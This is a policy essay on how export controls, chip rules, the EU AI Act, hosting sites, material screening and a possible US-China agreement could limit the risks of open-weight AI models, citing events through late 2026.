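US export rules generally don't cover technology or software that anyone can obtain freely. In the 1990s, though, the government controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books, exported the books legally and scanned them abroad. The government relaxed the controls around the end of the decade.

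In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, the first US export control on model weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. As the essay *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded models with public weights, which left most open-source development outside the controls. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models.

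The exclusion had a practical basis, since exporters apply for licences to send something to a particular recipient and a public download has none. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A hosted model is much easier to control. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Cody reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

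### Which chokepoints are left?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, which are things that developers or users need and a government can reach.

The Commerce Department could arguably require an American company to get a licence before releasing weights, because the exemption for public technology doesn't cover them until they are published. A licence requirement would be a drastic step for an administration that wants American open models to spread, and it would probably be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections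 anyway. In other areas of speech law, these include clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review.

Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Both objections are strong against a rule for all open models but weaker against a rule for the few that cross a danger threshold, because most users could manage with a less capable model.

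Governments can also restrict access to chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they were not able to buy. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and takes effect after 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027.

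This could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it won't affect the ones people already have. It could also give Chinese companies more reason to publish weights, since users who download a model supply their own chips.

Closed models are a third chokepoint, because open-weight developers can train on their answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company responded by preventing users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that could extract the model's reasoning. Such measures work across borders because every request passes through Anthropic's servers, but they can't stop a developer from making the same progress independently.

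### Washington's hesitation over Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered several restrictions on Chinese open models and adopted few of them. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered restricting supply chains and using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

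By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Tech Policy Press reports that some officials then suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

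Adding a developer to the US Entity List would have a limited effect on misuse, because the list mainly governs what people send to a company and would not by itself forbid anyone to download that company's model. Supply-chain rules could go further by stopping American businesses from hosting or selling the model.

Shortly before a November conference in Wuzhen, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a Chinese state media report. The order may protect government data, but it doesn't restrict criminals' use of the models.

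Most of these proposals respond to worries about data, competition and intellectual property. A rule designed to prevent misuse would be based on what a model can do and would apply equally to an American model that was just as dangerous.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure.

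China's draft export rules cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. They do not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the US Commerce Department in June treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. China's approach protects the technology while letting Chinese companies keep selling services abroad.

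China's export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so they would not affect published versions of Qwen or Kimi. It is less clear how they apply to new releases, because the commerce ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some of them will need a licence. If the ministry required licences for unpublished weights, it could hold back a dangerous model before its release.

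The ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and so threaten critical infrastructure. But the draft as a whole looks more like an attempt to protect valuable technology. It also covers solar power and chip design, and the biotechnology items that AsiaOne describes concern ownership of new therapies, not dangerous pathogens. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

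Chinese officials may be considering stricter limits. Reuters reported in July that they had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. But in the same month, Trivium China (2026) took President Xi's support for open source as a sign that Beijing would use the popularity of Chinese models for as long as it could. The exemption for public technology fits that strategy.

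### How the AI Act reaches a provider abroad

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market. This includes free models if the provider supplies them as part of a commercial activity. A company such as Z.ai probably falls under the Act when it posts weights that Europeans can download, while a hobbyist abroad may not.

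If an open-source model poses systemic risk, the EU's AI Office can send questions to the provider's EU representative. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must stop representing it and tell the office. For other open-source models, the office may have nobody in Europe to contact.

If a foreign provider ignores the Commission's questions, the Commission can fine it. The Commission can also download the weights, as anyone can, and test the model without the provider's help. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to withdraw the model.

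Enforcing these rules depends on what the provider has to lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there and runs the shopping site AliExpress, so it has good reason to cooperate. A Chinese laboratory with no European office or income could ignore a fine, because a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce it.

When a government acts against the developer of an open-weight model, it tends to restrict the app while the weights remain available, as happened with DeepSeek in Italy. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

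The Commission would have more influence over companies inside the EU, and few of them would build on a recalled model. European authorities can also order hosting services to act against illegal content, though it is untested whether a model that breaks the AI Act counts as illegal content.

### Hosting sites and rented computers

Non-proliferation policy usually works by tracking things that are hard to make or move. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is studying how far this applies to AI. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* notes that computing power, data, talent and cost matter differently for language models than for autonomous weapons such as drones, so the two may need different governance. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source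 AI among malicious groups.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major one.

A few hosting sites, including Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, distribute models to most users, so a common policy could have a wide effect. They could refuse models advertised for attacks and require test results for the most capable models overall. The Truth on the Market essay *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. But if only Hugging Face tightened its rules, people could upload the same file to a site in another country or share it as a torrent.

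Companies that rent out computers have more control over the largest models than over smaller ones, because most individuals would have to rent the equipment needed to run the largest. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding the weights alone would take nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or five at half a byte per parameter. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

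A business that sells ready-made access to an open model can filter requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. A business that rents out bare machines can check its customers' identities, but it usually can't see what they are doing unless it inspects their data, which would defeat the purpose of private hosting. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Without similar rules elsewhere, an attacker could rent from a provider abroad.

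### DNA, chemicals and patches

Controls on materials, such as the screening of DNA orders in the American AI Action Plan, work regardless of which AI model an attacker used. Suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A customer refused by one supplier can try another, so screening works best when every country requires it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act, which would go further than the American plan.

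AI could also help people disguise what they are ordering. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that screening software missed some toxins that AI had redesigned. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Governments can still restrict access to chemical weapons ingredients after a model's weights cross borders. The United States, China and every EU country belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals and lets inspectors visit plants that make them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. An open model doesn't make the listed chemicals any easier to buy, but the controls have gaps because many ordinary industrial chemicals are also dangerous.

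Software has no equivalent of a restricted ingredient. The best defence is to fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and governments can require this of companies they regulate. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates. The law covers products sold in Europe wherever their makers are based, and a fix made for European customers usually reaches everybody else.

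International cooperation on software flaws is harder because each government has a reason to withhold information that would help the other defend itself. China requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

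*Beyond the Binary* recommends this kind of investment in resilience, alongside duties for platforms and independent evaluators. Resilience is the most dependable response to models that are already public. But it is slow and expensive to build, and it protects poorer countries and small organisations last.

### Could the United States and China agree on open releases?

After meeting in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

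The published statements on the U.S.-China AI dialogue don't mention open weights. They also leave unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but this is weak evidence of progress.

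Hedlin reasonably argues that standards are easier to agree on when both countries publish strong open models. Open weights also let each government download and test the other country's models, so neither has to rely on the other's word about what a company released. An agreement on closed models would need inspections or trust.

An agreement would have to deter bad releases, because by the time one side finds a violation, the weights are public and the other side can't recall them. Both governments could require their own developers to test models after fine-tuning, and could warn each other before a developer releases the weights of a particularly capable model.

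Biology is the best place for the United States and China to start cooperating. Neither government gains if an amateur can make a pathogen, and most users would lose little if developers filtered out specialist virology. The two governments could agree on which subjects developers should exclude without exchanging dangerous material. Shared cyber standards would be more difficult, because both countries conduct cyber operations and a good test of hacking ability can reveal what its makers know how to attack. A fixed delay before release to give defenders time, like the two weeks before GLM-5.3's release, would be easier to negotiate because neither side would have to disclose its tests.

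An agreement between the United States and China would leave out Mistral and any developer that moved elsewhere. The EU could close part of that gap by accepting the same tests under its Code of Practice. The two governments could also use the incident channel for warnings about open models without waiting for a treaty, if they agreed that an unusually dangerous release counts as an incident.
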